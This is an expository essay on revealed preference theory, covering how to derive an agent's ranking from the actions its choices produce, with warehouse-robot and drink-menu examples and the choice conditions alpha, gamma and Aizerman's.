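# Deriving an agent's preferences from the actions its choices produce

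## Actions, world-states and orderings

In decision theory and economics, a preference is an agent's ranking of one thing above another. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. In formal work, theorists usually start with a ranking, or a utility function (a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent ranks higher), and predict that the agent will choose the highest-ranked option. One can also work in the opposite direction and try to define the ranking using only the actions open to the agent and which of those actions its choices produce, without assuming a utility function or asking the agent what it wants.

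According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson began this project in 1938, when he proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson recalled that utility theory had by then become nearly circular, because economists held that people acted to maximise their satisfaction and assumed that whatever people did maximised it. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes his replacement, in which a consumer who picks one bundle of goods when another was available reveals a preference for the bundle she picked.

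Samuelson had shoppers in mind, and a shopper's options are easy to list because they are the bundles within the budget. Describing the options of agents in general takes more care.

### What an agent can do

An agent's choice shows a preference only over actions it could have taken instead. A person who never floats up to the ceiling does not show a preference for the floor, because they cannot float. Defining preference from choice therefore requires a definition of "could have taken". The ordinary word "can" is too loose to supply one, since a pianist can play the piano, in the sense of having the skill, even when there is no piano in the building.

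Wolfgang Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, illustrates the relevant sense of "can" with two cases. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will reach the ground whatever they think about it, while a hiker at a junction will go left or right depending on what they believe and want. The contrast suggests that what an agent can do depends on its psychology, but an agent can't do everything that some change in its psychology would bring about. Coming to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia is a change in psychology that would bring about that belief, yet nobody who knows better can simply decide to believe it.

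Schwarz's repair is to add an intermediate step: beliefs and desires cause a decision, and the decision causes the act. A decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. An agent can do something, in the sense that matters for choice, if some available decision would bring it about. The agent can therefore turn left at the junction but can't form the belief about Sydney, because no available decision would produce that belief. Schwarz's "decision" is the "choice" in the definition of an available action as one that some choice open to the agent would produce. A decision need not be conscious, and in a robot it could be a command to the motors.

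None of this requires that the agent could have acted otherwise with its past and the laws of nature held fixed. Schwarz points out that people who build artificial agents assume they can predict an agent's actions from its internal architecture and inputs, and still use decision theory. A hiker who was always going to turn left still had the right-hand path available, because with different desires they would have decided to take it and would have succeeded.

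Whether an attempt would have worked depends on circumstances as well as skill. In an example from Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency*, Jones is lost in the woods and his phone's battery is dead. He knows how to navigate by the map on his phone, but no decision he makes now will bring the map up. He can try to use the map, but using it is not available to him.

Schwarz admits that the account is vague about which variations in an agent's desires count as possible. Suppose someone with severe arachnophobia leaves a spider on the wall alone. If wanting to touch it is a "possible variation" in their desires, then touching it was available and they passed it over. If it isn't, touching the spider was never an option, and an observer can't infer from their behaviour how they rank touching it against leaving it alone. The ranking derived from the behaviour therefore depends on which answer is right,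 and the behaviour alone can't settle that.

Schwarz also proposes three conditions on how a theorist should list an agent's options:

- The agent must be able to make each option true. A list for the hiker that included lifting off into the sky would be a bad list, since lifting off might well come out on top.
- The list must cover every act the agent can perform, so it cannot offer left and leave out right.
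- No option may be a vaguer version of another. Someone who can raise their left hand or their right hand does not have "raising a hand" as a further option.

He offers no proof of these and claims only that they are intuitive and fit together well. The first two matter most for deriving preferences. The agent will seem to have rejected any act on the list that it cannot perform, and the derivation will miss any preference involving an act that the agent can perform but the list omits.

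### Available actions and invoked actions

A menu is the set of actions available in one situation. An agent invokes an action from a menu when a choice it is disposed to make there produces that action. At a junction where a hiker can turn left or right, the menu is {left, right}, and a hiker disposed to turn left invokes left. Turning right is still available, because the hiker could make a choice that would produce it, but the hiker does not invoke it.

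C(M) is the set of options the agent would choose from a menu M, and it may have several members. For example, suppose a counter serves tea, coffee and water, and a person would choose tea on some visits and coffee on others, but never water. Then C({tea, coffee, water}) = {tea, coffee}. An observer who watches a single visit sees the person choose one drink, which is only part of C(M).

Economists call C a choice function if everything in C(M) belongs to M and C(M) has at least one member whenever M does. The second requirement holds even for a customer who freezes at the counter and orders nothing, because standing there is also an action, and a menu that covers everything the customer can do will include it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads C(M) a little differently, as the options that a deliberating agent has not ruled out. The two readings differ for an agent with a fixed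 habit, such as a customer who has nothing against coffee but always says "tea".

### From actions to states

People seldom care about an action for its own sake. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a load of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm or build a shelter. So it makes sense to rank what the actions lead to. A world-state is a complete description of how things are after an action, at the level of detail the model uses.

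Let A be the set of available actions, and let f map each action to the state it leads to. The menu of states is then M = {f(a) : a in A}. A state belongs to C(M) if the agent takes at least one action that leads to it.

The map can send several actions to the same state. Suppose a customer can reach for the tea with either hand or take the coffee, and always reaches for the tea with the right hand. If the states record only the drink, there are two states, and passing over the left-handed reach reveals no preference, because it leads to the same state as the right-handed one. If the states also record which hand was used, there are three, and the customer appears to rank right-handed tea above left-handed tea. The preferences we can derive therefore depend on how much detail the states record. Writing C(M) for a menu of states M also assumes that the agent brings about the same states whenever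 the menu offers the same states, and some ordinary behaviour violates this assumption.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent may not know what its actions will lead to. Schwarz discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but Jill has no way to find out which. She sensibly gives drug A. Suppose that B is in fact the cure. The true map then takes A to relief, B to a cure and C to death. All three actions are available, so Jill brings about relief when she could have brought about a cure. Someone who inferred her preferences from the true map would wrongly conclude that she prefers relief to a cure.

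The standard remedy, which Schwarz traces to the statistician Leonard Savage, treats an action as a function from "states of nature" to outcomes. For example, giving drug B leads to recovery if B is the cure and to death if C is the cure. A state of nature is a way things may already be when the agent acts, whereas a world-state describes how things are afterwards. If the agent knows which state of nature holds, Savage's function gives just one outcome for each action. The map f describes this simpler case, so rankings derived from it are reliable only to the extent that the agent knows what its actions will bring about.

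### The vocabulary of orderings

The notation x ≻ y means that the agent ranks x above y, which is called strict preference. A tie, written x ~ y, means that the agent counts the two as equally good, and x ≽ y means that either x ≻ y or x ~ y. The table lists the properties that such relations may have, using rankings of tea, coffee and water as examples.

| Property | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
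| Irreflexive | The agent ranks nothing above itself. | Never tea ≻ tea. |
| Asymmetric | If x ≻ y, then not y ≻ x. | Given tea ≻ coffee, never coffee ≻ tea as well. |
| Acyclic | There is no chain x ≻ y ≻ ... ≻ x. | Never tea ≻ coffee ≻ water ≻ tea. |
| Transitive | If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. | Tea ≻ coffee and coffee ≻ water bring tea ≻ water with them. |
| Complete | For any x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. | Between tea and water, one comes above the other or they tie. |
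| Strict partial order | ≻ is irreflexive and transitive. | Tea ≻ water, and coffee has no ranking against either. |
| Weak order | ≽ is complete and transitive. | Tea ~ coffee, and both ≻ water. |

Some of these properties imply others. Acyclicity forbids cycles of every length, including x ≻ x and x ≻ y ≻ x, so an acyclic relation is also irreflexive and asymmetric. A strict partial order is acyclic because transitivity would shorten a cycle such as tea ≻ coffee ≻ water ≻ tea to tea ≻ tea, which irreflexivity rules out. But an acyclic relation need not be a strict partial order. If an agent ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, but has no ranking between tea and water, its preferences are acyclic but not transitive.

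A weak order is more restrictive than a strict partial order because its ties must also be transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the one before. Nobody can taste one grain, so a drinker may count every cup as tied with its neighbour, yet still prefer the first cup to the last. If ties were transitive, these 999 ties would make the first and last cups tied too, contradicting that preference. If she prefers one cup to another exactly when it has at least fifty fewer grains, her preference relation is irreflexive and transitive, so it is a strict partial order, but treating the unranked pairs as ties does not give a weak order.

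### Maximal elements, best elements, ties and gaps

A drink on a menu is maximal if the agent ranks nothing else on the menu above it, and best if the agent ranks it at least as high as everything on the menu. A best element is always maximal, but the converse requires a complete ranking. An agent might rank tea above water and have no ranking between coffee and either of them. On a menu of all three, tea and coffee are both maximal, because the agent ranks nothing above either, but neither is best, because the agent ranks neither at least as high as the other. A theory on which agents choose only best elements would leave this agent with nothing to choose, which is a good reason to work with maximal elements when a ranking may be incomplete.

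*Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a paper on mathematical models of choice, derives choices from preferences by assigning to each finite menu the set of its maximal elements. It also notes that one can replace a preference relation that contains ties with one that contains none and keep the same maximal elements in every finite menu, because maximality depends only on which options the agent ranks strictly above others. This matters a good deal for deriving preferences from choices.

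"No strict preference" is therefore ambiguous, and choices from these menus may not resolve the ambiguity. An agent who invokes both tea and coffee from {tea, coffee} may count them as equally good, or may have no view about how they compare. The usual way to tell the two apart is to improve one option slightly, for instance by adding a biscuit to the tea. If the agent counted the drinks as equally good, it should now prefer the tea with the biscuit to the coffee. If it still has no preference between them, it has a preferential gap.

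The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in an agent's preferences by whether, and in how many ways, the agent could fill them. A person who has not yet thought about two drinks may be able to reach only one ranking on reflection. Another person could reach any of several rankings, with nothing yet determining which. Some comparisons may never be resolved, such as whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Any of these agents might still have to act before forming a preference, and an observer would then see a choice with no preference behind it.

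## An agent with three reachable states: from invoked actions to a ranking

A warehouse robot ends every shift at one of three charging docks, x, y and z. Its controller can only issue commands that name a dock, so the robot cannot choose to end up anywhere else. Crates sometimes block a dock, and the robot then has to use another. The world-states are "charging at x", "charging at y" and "charging at z". For now, exactly one action leads to each state, so an action and its state can share a letter.

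Three states can form seven non-empty menus. The robot has no choice to make in the three menus that contain only one dock, so we have to derive its ranking of the docks from the other four: {x, y}, {y, z}, {x, z} and {x, y, z}.

The derivation needs three assumptions. First, every non-empty finite menu is possible, which here means crates could block any combination of docks except all three. Second, the robot invokes at least one option from every menu. Third, the choice does not depend on anything that happens after it.

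That last assumption is easy to overlook. The essay *a confusion about preference orderings* describes an agent in state A that would most like to be in C and prefers A to B. It can't move directly from A to C, but it can get there through B, so any agent that can plan a little goes to B. An observer who looked only at the first move would wrongly conclude that the agent ranks B above A. To rule this out for the robot, suppose someone carries it back to the same starting point every morning, so that where it docks tonight doesn't affect its options tomorrow.

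### Three definitions of "ranked above"

The definitions below assemble standard parts from the theory of choice functions.

- Pairwise reading: x ≻ y if C({x, y}) = {x}. Offered just these two, the agent invokes only x.
- Some-menu reading: x ≻ y if some menu M contains both, with x in C(M) and y not in C(M). At least once, the agent invokes x and passes over y.
- Every-menu reading: x ≻ y if no menu M that contains x has y in C(M). The agent never invokes y when it could have had x.

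The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* gives the pairwise and some-menu readings as two separate methods of constructing preferences from choices. The every-menu reading corresponds to the strict part of a method that the entry applies to consumers. Under that method, x ranks above y if the agent chooses x at least once when y is available and never chooses y when x is available. The first condition adds nothing when every menu is possible, because {x, y} is itself a menu, and an agent that doesn't invoke y from it has to invoke x.

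The every-menu reading implies the pairwise reading, which in turn implies the some-menu reading. If x ≻ y on the every-menu reading, the agent doesn't invoke y from {x, y}, because that menu contains x. It invokes something, so C({x, y}) = {x}, and x ≻ y on the pairwise reading too. If x ≻ y on the pairwise reading, then {x, y} is a menu from which the agent invokes x and passes over y, which is all the some-menu reading requires.

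The readings also differ in how much evidence they require. One menu is enough to establish a some-menu ranking, and no choice from another menu can overturn it. A pairwise ranking depends on one particular menu. An every-menu ranking depends on all the menus that contain both options, and a single contrary choice overturns it. Any two docks appear together in two menus when there are three docks in total, and in 256 when there are ten.

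### A robot whose choices go round in a circle

Suppose first that the robot works from a list, with x at the top, then y, then z, and drives to the first free dock on the list. Then all three readings agree, giving x ≻ y, y ≻ z and x ≻ z, which is the order of the list.

The robot now runs a different program. The docks stand around a circular track, with x, y and z in clockwise order. When crates block one dock, the robot drives to the next one clockwise. For instance, if z is blocked, it drives to x, so C({x, y}) = {x}. When all three docks are free, it drives to x.

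| Menu | Robot with a list invokes | Cyclic robot invokes |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x | x |
| {y, z} | y | y |
| {x, z} | x | z |
| {x, y, z} | x | x |

The two robots behave differently on only one menu, {x, z}, but that is enough to pull the readings apart.

| Pair of docks | Pairwise | Some-menu | Every-menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x ≻ y | x ≻ y | x ≻ y |
| y and z | y ≻ z | y ≻ z | y ≻ z |
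| x and z | z ≻ x | x ≻ z and z ≻ x | no ranking |

On the pairwise reading, the cyclic robot ranks x above y, y above z and z above x. The menu {x, y, z} has no maximal element, since each dock has another ranked above it. Yet the robot goes to x every time it faces that menu, so the pairwise ranking can't explain its choice.

The some-menu reading does worse because its strict preference isn't even asymmetric. With y blocked, the robot goes to z and passes over x, so z ≻ x. With nothing blocked, it goes to x and passes over z, so x ≻ z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that strict preference may fail to be transitive on either reading. It also claims that the weak preference built from the some-menu reading is always complete, but the cyclic robot is a counterexample. The entry counts one option as weakly preferred to another when the other is not strictly preferred to it.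 Since x and z are each strictly preferred to the other, neither is weakly preferred.

One could object that the some-menu reading infers too much from a single choice. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a result about agents that choose among states over several timesteps, infers less. If an optimal policy sometimes chooses A over B when both are reachable, this shows only that A is worth at least as much as B. If the policy also sometimes chooses B over A, the two must be worth the same. For the cyclic robot, this means that x is worth at least as much as y, y as z, and z as x, so all three docks are equally good and there is no contradiction. But a robot that didn't care where it charged could follow any rule, so this conclusion makes the choices consistent by treating them as uninformative.

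Another response is to assign each preference to a time. Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026), in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, restate the economist Ludwig von Mises's theory of purposeful action in formal logic. Their system has separate relations for performing an action, for having it available and for the end it aims at. An act records a preference at the moment of acting, and they prove that this recorded preference is asymmetric. No axiom ties the agent's ranking at one time to its ranking at another. The robot could therefore rank z above x on Monday, when crates block y, and x above z on Tuesday, when they don't, without contradiction.

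Assigning dates to the preferences works for a record of acts, but C(M) describes what the robot is disposed to do from each menu. The robot has all of those dispositions on Monday, whichever docks are free that night, so the conflict between x and z is already in its program.

The every-menu reading gives x ≻ y, because the robot never goes to y when x is free, and y ≻ z, because it never goes to z when y is free. It leaves x and z unranked, because the robot sometimes goes to x when z is free and sometimes goes to z when x is free. This ranking has no cycle, but it isn't transitive, because x ≻ y and y ≻ z hold but x ≻ z doesn't.

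The cyclic robot goes to z when the choice is {x, z}, so inferring x ≻ z by logic alone would attribute to it a preference that its behaviour contradicts. Adding x ≻ z would turn the result into an ordered list, but that list is the other robot's ranking.

### Why the every-menu ranking has no cycles

The every-menu ranking had no cycle in that example because, given the assumptions above, it is acyclic for any agent, however it behaves.

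To see why, suppose there were a cycle x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ ... ≻ xₙ ≻ x₁. Let M be the menu that contains exactly the members of the cycle, which is a possible menu because it is finite. The agent never invokes x₂ when x₁ is available, so it doesn't invoke x₂ from M. In the same way, each later member is ruled out by the one before it, and x₁ is ruled out by xₙ. So the agent invokes nothing from M, which contradicts the assumption that it always invokes something. The argument also covers the shortest cycle, x ≻ x, since an agent whose only option is x invokes x.

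The result can fail if either assumption is dropped. Suppose crates always block at least one dock. Then the menu {x, y, z} never arises, and the cyclic robot's remaining choices give x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x on the every-menu reading as well. The same cycle appears if {x, y, z} is possible but the robot invokes nothing when it faces that menu.

In the second case, the cycle among the docks remains even if we count freezing as an action, as with the customer who orders nothing. Freezing then adds a fourth state, "stranded", and the robot invokes something from every menu it faces. But if it can always freeze, "stranded" is on every menu, so the menu {x, y, z} on its own is impossible. A modeller who counts doing nothing as an action therefore can't take it for granted that every menu is possible. The assumption has to cover what the robot would do if it couldn't freeze, and there may be no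 way to test that.

When both assumptions hold, the link between the ranking and behaviour follows almost directly from the definition. Suppose the agent invokes x from M. The agent never invokes x when some y with y ≻ x is available, so M contains no such y, and x is maximal in M. Since the agent invokes something from every finite menu, every finite menu has a maximal element.

The restriction to finite menus matters. An agent that picks the largest number from any finite list ranks each whole number above every smaller one, and this ranking has no cycles. But the menu of all whole numbers has no maximal element, because there is always a larger number.

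The converse is false, since an option can be maximal in a menu without the agent invoking it. From {x, z} the cyclic robot invokes only z, but x is also maximal because the every-menu reading doesn't rank the two. Each of the other three menus has exactly one maximal dock, and the robot goes to it. An observer who knew the ranking could therefore predict the robot's behaviour on those menus but would have to guess on {x, z}.

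The every-menu reading gives as many strict preferences as possible without ranking an available option above one that the agent invoked. Let R be any relation on the states under which whatever the agent invokes is maximal in its menu. If R ranks x above y, then y is not maximal in any menu that contains x, so the agent never invokes y from such a menu. That is what x ≻ y means on the every-menu reading, so the every-menu reading includes every ranking in R.

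A ranking rationalises an agent's choices if its maximal elements in each menu are exactly the options the agent invokes there. Suppose some relation R does this. The every-menu ranking contains everything in R, so it rules out at least as many options, and it never rules out an option that the agent invokes. Its maximal elements are therefore also exactly what the agent invokes, so if any ranking rationalises an agent's choices, the every-menu ranking does. For the cyclic robot, the every-menu ranking leaves an extra maximal dock in {x, z}, so no ranking rationalises the robot's choices. A ranking that made z the only maximal dock in {x, z} would have to put z above x, and then x couldn't be maximal in {x, y, z}, where the robot goes to x.

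The every-menu reading is useful for deriving an ordering because its rankings never conflict with one another or with the agent's choices. That doesn't make it the correct account of what "prefers" means. Someone who thinks of a preference as a comparison between two things alone may reasonably want the pairwise reading and accept that some agents have cyclic preferences. The every-menu reading may also leave an erratic agent with hardly any rankings. If the agent sometimes invokes each option when each other option is on the menu, the every-menu ranking is empty, so it is trivially acyclic and every element of every menu is maximal.

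### From actions to states

So far each dock has had one action leading to it. Usually an agent can bring about the same state in several ways, and an observer sees the agent act before working out what the act was for. In the usual decision-theoretic model, an agent has preferences over acts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the related point that it is more realistic to assume that only the choices over acts can be observed.

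A second robot works in a warehouse with two docks, x and y. Two routes lead to x: a 20-metre corridor (action a1) and a 60-metre detour (action a2). One 40-metre route leads to y (action b). Crates can block any of the routes, and the robot always takes the shortest open route. On all three readings, it ranks a1 above b, b above a2, and a1 above a2, and this ranking rationalises all its choices of action.

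| Routes open | Route the robot takes | States on the menu | State it brings about |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | a1 | x | x |
| a1, b | a1 | x, y | x |
| a2, b | b | x, y | y |
| a1, a2, b | a1 | x, y | x |

A problem arises when an observer records only the dock. With a1 and b open, the robot could charge at x or y, and it charges at x. With a2 and b open, it could again charge at x or y, but it charges at y. The menu of states is {x, y} in both situations, so C({x, y}) has no definite value. The pairwise reading depends entirely on that value, so it gives no ranking of the docks. On the some-menu reading, the robot ranks x above y and also y above x.

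Merging the two situations wouldn't help much. If C({x, y}) contained every state the robot brings about when x and y are both on offer, it would be {x, y}, and the robot would look undecided between the docks. But in each situation the robot will do exactly one thing, and it cares about how far it has to drive, which the list of docks leaves out.

Moving safely from actions to states requires a further condition, that actions with the same result are invoked alike. More precisely, let f(A) be the set of states to which the actions in A lead, and let f(C(A)) be the set of states that the agent brings about from A. The same-result condition holds if any two menus of actions A and B with f(A) = f(B) also have f(C(A)) = f(C(B)). The states that the agent brings about then depend only on the states available, so C(M) has exactly one value for each menu of states M.

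The condition requires only that a change in the routes to a state doesn't change whether the agent brings that state about. The agent may still treat such actions differently in other respects. A customer who always reaches for the tea with the right hand can satisfy the condition, provided that they would still take the tea with the left hand if their right arm were in a sling.

The condition holds if adding an action to a menu never changes the states the agent brings about when another action on the menu already leads to the same state as the new one. Suppose menus A and B offer the same states, and combine them into one larger menu. Going from A to the combined menu adds only actions whose results A already offered, so the agent brings about the same states from both. The same is true of B, so the agent brings about the same states from A as from B. The second robot fails this test when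 someone clears the short corridor. With a2 and b open it charges at y, and once a1 is open as well it charges at x, although it could already reach x.

If the same-result condition holds, everything proved about menus of actions carries over to menus of states. If it fails, the every-menu reading still gives an acyclic ranking of states, provided x ≻ y means that the agent never takes an action that leads to y when some action on the menu leads to x. As before, a cycle is impossible because the agent could not invoke any action from a menu with one action leading to each state in the cycle. But without the condition, the ranking of states may lose most of the information in the ranking of actions. For example, the second robot has a complete ranking of its three routes but no ranking of its two docks.

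The wording of the list of actions can hide this. Suppose the list reads "go to x" and "go to y", where "go to x" covers both the corridor and the detour. *Language-based Decisions* (2021) studies agents that choose among actions described this loosely. It proves that, under suitable assumptions, the agent acts as if it first made each vague action definite, roughly by taking the closest situation in which the description is true, and then evaluated the definite version. If the robot did something like this, "go to x" would mean a1 on most nights, and an observer would see a steady preference for x. On a night when crates blocked the corridor, "go to x" would mean a2, and the preference would appear to reverse, although the robot had not changed.

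Adding the distance driven to each state's description would remove the conflict, because "at x after 20 metres" and "at x after 60 metres" would be different states.

### States the agent can't reach

Suppose the warehouse has another dock, w, behind a wall with no door. No command to the robot's motors would get it there, so w is on no menu. The pairwise and some-menu readings give w no place in the ranking, because both require a menu that contains w. The every-menu reading ranks x above w if the robot never invokes w from a menu that contains x, which is true because w is on no menu. It also ranks w above x, because no menu contains w and so the robot never invokes x from a menu that does. For the same reason, it ranks w above itself.

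These results come from the definition's wording, so we can't learn anything about the robot from them. To avoid them, the definition should apply only to states that appear together on some menu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version for consumers has a similar safeguard, requiring the agent to choose one option at least once while the other is available. The assumption that every menu is possible must then cover only menus of reachable states.

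Two states can also both be reachable without ever being on the same menu. Suppose the robot works in two buildings and a movable dock, y, travels with it. In one building it can reach x and y and goes to x, and in the other it can reach y and w and goes to y. It never chooses between x and w, so an observer who concludes that it ranks x above w is assuming that its ranking is transitive. The every-menu reading doesn't guarantee that, as the cyclic robot showed.

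In ordinary speech, people have preferences about things they can't bring about. A farmer may want rain tomorrow, though none of the farmer's choices can produce it. Economists' models usually allow such preferences. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes a model in which an agent ranks a number of foods, including bread, and a constraint rules out bread. The agent then picks the highest-ranked food that remains. Someone who saw only the agent's choices under that constraint couldn't tell whether bread was at the top of the ranking or the bottom.

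One might try to recover such preferences by asking what the agent would do if it could reach the state. *a confusion about preference orderings* notes that when people draw an arrow from one state to another, they may mean, among other things, that the agent would move that way if it could get from any state to any other. This is reasonable for the walled-off dock, since someone could cut a doorway and watch where the robot goes, or read its program, which may already contain a rule for w.

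The farmer's case is much less clear. A farmer with a switch that controlled the rain would have to think about the neighbours' hay and who would get the blame for a flood. The thought experiment adds a new action, with new consequences for the farmer to care about, so what that farmer would do with the switch needn't match what the actual farmer wants from the weather.

The alternative is to stop defining preference by choice. Komendarczyk and colleagues treat the agent's order of ends as a basic term of their theory. Choices are the only way to observe this order, and an axiom requires it to agree with the choices already made, but it can rank two ends before any act has revealed the ranking. A ranking built only from invoked actions has to leave rain and drought unranked. Under a theory like theirs, we can say that the farmer prefers rain, but only by assuming an order that the farmer's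 choices don't supply.

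## Four small choice tables: which conditions give transitivity and a best element

The every-menu ranking has no cycles, but it need not be transitive, and an option can be maximal in a menu without the agent invoking it. Whether either problem arises depends on how the agent's choices from one menu relate to those from larger and smaller menus. Economists have identified several conditions on that relationship, and four agents are enough to distinguish them. Each agent is a robot choosing among the docks x, y and z. As before, any combination of docks can be free, the robot always invokes at least one, and each dock has one route leading to it.

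- The orderly agent works from a list with x at the top, then y, then z.
- The cyclic agent drives clockwise from a blocked dock to the next free one, and goes to x when all three are free.
- The tie agent wants a short drive but measures distance badly. Dock x is 20 metres away, y is 40 and z is 60, and the robot notices a difference only if it exceeds 30 metres. It will go to any free dock unless another free one is noticeably nearer.
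- The two-order agent draws lots each evening to decide whether to use the nearest free dock or the one with the cheapest electricity. Dock y is the nearest and z the cheapest, while x comes second on both counts.

| Menu | Orderly agent | Cyclic agent | Tie agent | Two-order agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x | x | x, y | x, y |
| {y, z} | y | y | y, z | y, z |
| {x, z} | x | z | x | x, z |
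| {x, y, z} | x | x | x, y | y, z |

The orderly agent satisfies every condition below. Each of the others fails at least one.

### Alpha: when options disappear

Alpha requires that if the agent invokes x from a menu, it also invokes x from any smaller menu that still contains x. In symbols, with ∈ for "is in" and ⊆ for "is contained in":

If x ∈ S ⊆ T and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S).

In *Interpreting, Axiomatising and Representing Coherent Choice Functions in Terms of Desirability*, De Bock and De Cooman (2019) state the same condition in terms of rejection. If an agent rejects an option from a menu, it must still reject that option when more are added. The cyclic agent fails alpha because it goes to x when all three docks are free but to z when crates block y, even though x is still free.

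Under alpha, the pairwise and every-menu readings are equivalent. The every-menu reading always implies the pairwise one. For the converse, suppose the agent invokes only x from {x, y}. If it invoked y from some larger menu containing x, alpha would require it to invoke y from {x, y} too, which it doesn't. So it never invokes y when x is available, which is the every-menu reading of x ≻ y. An observer who knows that alpha holds can therefore learn the whole every-menu ranking of ten docks from 45 pairs, instead of checking all 1,013 menus with more than one dock.

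Any agent whose pairwise ranking has a cycle therefore fails alpha, whatever it does when offered every option in the cycle at once. If alpha held, the pairwise ranking would be the same as the every-menu ranking, which has no cycles.

However, choices from pairs alone can't show whether alpha holds. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) describes a shopper who takes apples over bananas, kiwis or dates when offered any two of them. Offered bananas and kiwis, the shopper will take either, and takes each of them over dates. These choices give a complete and transitive ranking with apples at the top and dates at the bottom. But when all four fruits are on offer, the shopper will take either apples or dates, which violates alpha. The every-menu reading drops every ranking that puts dates below another fruit, because the shopper will take dates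 when all the others are available.

### Gamma: when menus are combined

Alpha doesn't ensure that an agent's choices follow a ranking. The two-order agent satisfies alpha because the nearest dock on a menu stays the nearest when other docks close, and the cheapest stays the cheapest. The agent invokes both docks from every pair, so the pairwise and every-menu readings leave all the docks unranked. All three are therefore maximal in {x, y, z}, yet the agent never goes to x when all three are free.

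The condition it fails is gamma, which requires that if the agent invokes x from each of two menus, it invokes x from the two combined:

If x ∈ C(S) and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S ∪ T).

The two-order agent will go to x when only x and y are free, because x is cheaper than y, and when only x and z are free, because x is nearer than z. When all three docks are free, it won't go to x, because x is neither the cheapest nor the nearest.

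Alpha and gamma together hold exactly when some ranking rationalises the agent's choices. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, credit this result to a 1971 paper by Amartya Sen. To show that the two conditions are sufficient, we assume both hold and use the pairwise ranking. If the agent invokes x from M, then by alpha it invokes x from {x, y} for every other y in M, so nothing in M ranks above x. Conversely, if nothing in M ranks above x, the agent invokes x from each of those pairs. The union of these pairs is M, so by gamma it invokes x from M. The agent therefore invokes exactly the maximal elements of M.

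Conversely, suppose a ranking rationalises the choices. If nothing in T ranks above x, nothing in any subset of T does, which gives alpha. If nothing in S or T ranks above x, nothing in S ∪ T does, which gives gamma.

Moulin's summary, *Choice functions over a finite set* (1985), uses "Chernoff" for alpha and "Expansion" for gamma. Another characterisation doesn't need every menu to be possible. In *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, Border (2012) writes x V y if the agent chooses x from at least one menu that contains y. He attributes to the economist Marcel Richter the theorem that if any relation rationalises the agent's choices, V does. If x and y share a menu, x V y is false exactly when the every-menu ranking puts y above x. Richter's theorem is therefore the counterpart, for "at least as good as", of the earlier result that the every-menu ranking rationalises an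 agent's choices if any ranking does.

### Aizerman's condition: transitivity

An agent can satisfy alpha and gamma and still have a ranking that isn't transitive. Suppose we change one entry in the cyclic agent's table so that the agent invokes both docks from {x, z}. The every-menu ranking is still x ≻ y and y ≻ z, with x and z unranked, but the agent now invokes exactly the maximal docks from every menu. Brandt and Harrenstein use an example with this structure.

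This agent still behaves oddly. When all three docks are free, it chooses neither y nor z, and y is the only dock ranked above z. If crates block y, z becomes acceptable, even though the agent was never going to use y.

Aizerman's condition rules this out. It takes its name from M. A. Aizerman, who developed it with A. V. Malishevski, and it requires that when a menu loses only options that the agent was passing over, the agent doesn't start invoking any of the others it was passing over:

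If C(T) ⊆ S ⊆ T, then C(S) ⊆ C(T).

In the modified table, T is {x, y, z} and C(T) is {x}. Removing y leaves S = {x, z}. The agent chooses z from S, although z is not in C(T).

If an agent satisfies Aizerman's condition, its every-menu ranking is transitive. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z, but the agent invokes z from some menu S that contains x. Then S can't contain y, because the agent never invokes z when y is available. Let T be S with y added. The agent doesn't invoke y from T, because T contains x. Everything it invokes from T is therefore in S, so Aizerman's condition gives C(S) ⊆ C(T), and the agent invokes z from T. This contradicts y ≻ z, because T contains y. Therefore x ≻ z.

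This argument uses neither alpha nor gamma, but without them the resulting ranking may contain little information. Suppose the cyclic agent made the same choices from pairs but was willing to go to any of the three docks when all were free. It would satisfy Aizerman's condition because it would reject nothing from the full menu. But it would also be willing to choose each dock when the other two were available, so the every-menu ranking would be empty and therefore trivially transitive.

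With all three conditions, the ranking is a strict partial order and the agent invokes exactly its maximal elements. Brandt and Harrenstein credit this theorem to the political scientist Thomas Schwartz, who also proved the converse. To see why the converse holds, suppose a strict partial order rationalises the choices, and C(T) ⊆ S ⊆ T. If an option x in S is not maximal in T, then some maximal element of T ranks above x, because T is finite and the ranking is transitive and has no cycles. The agent invokes that element from T, so it is in S, and x isn't maximal in S either. The agent therefore invokes nothing from S that it wouldn't invoke from T.

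The modified agent's ranking isn't transitive, but it still picks out x from {x, y, z}. This is a counterexample to a common argument for transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument that preferences must be transitive if they are to guide choice, because an agent with A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A can't use its ranking to choose from {A, B, C}. That is a good argument against cycles, but it doesn't establish transitivity.

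### Path independence: choosing in stages

People often choose from a long menu in stages, for example by shortlisting from each half and then choosing from the shortlists. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several axiomatisations of the idea that the division into stages shouldn't matter. The usual statement is:

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

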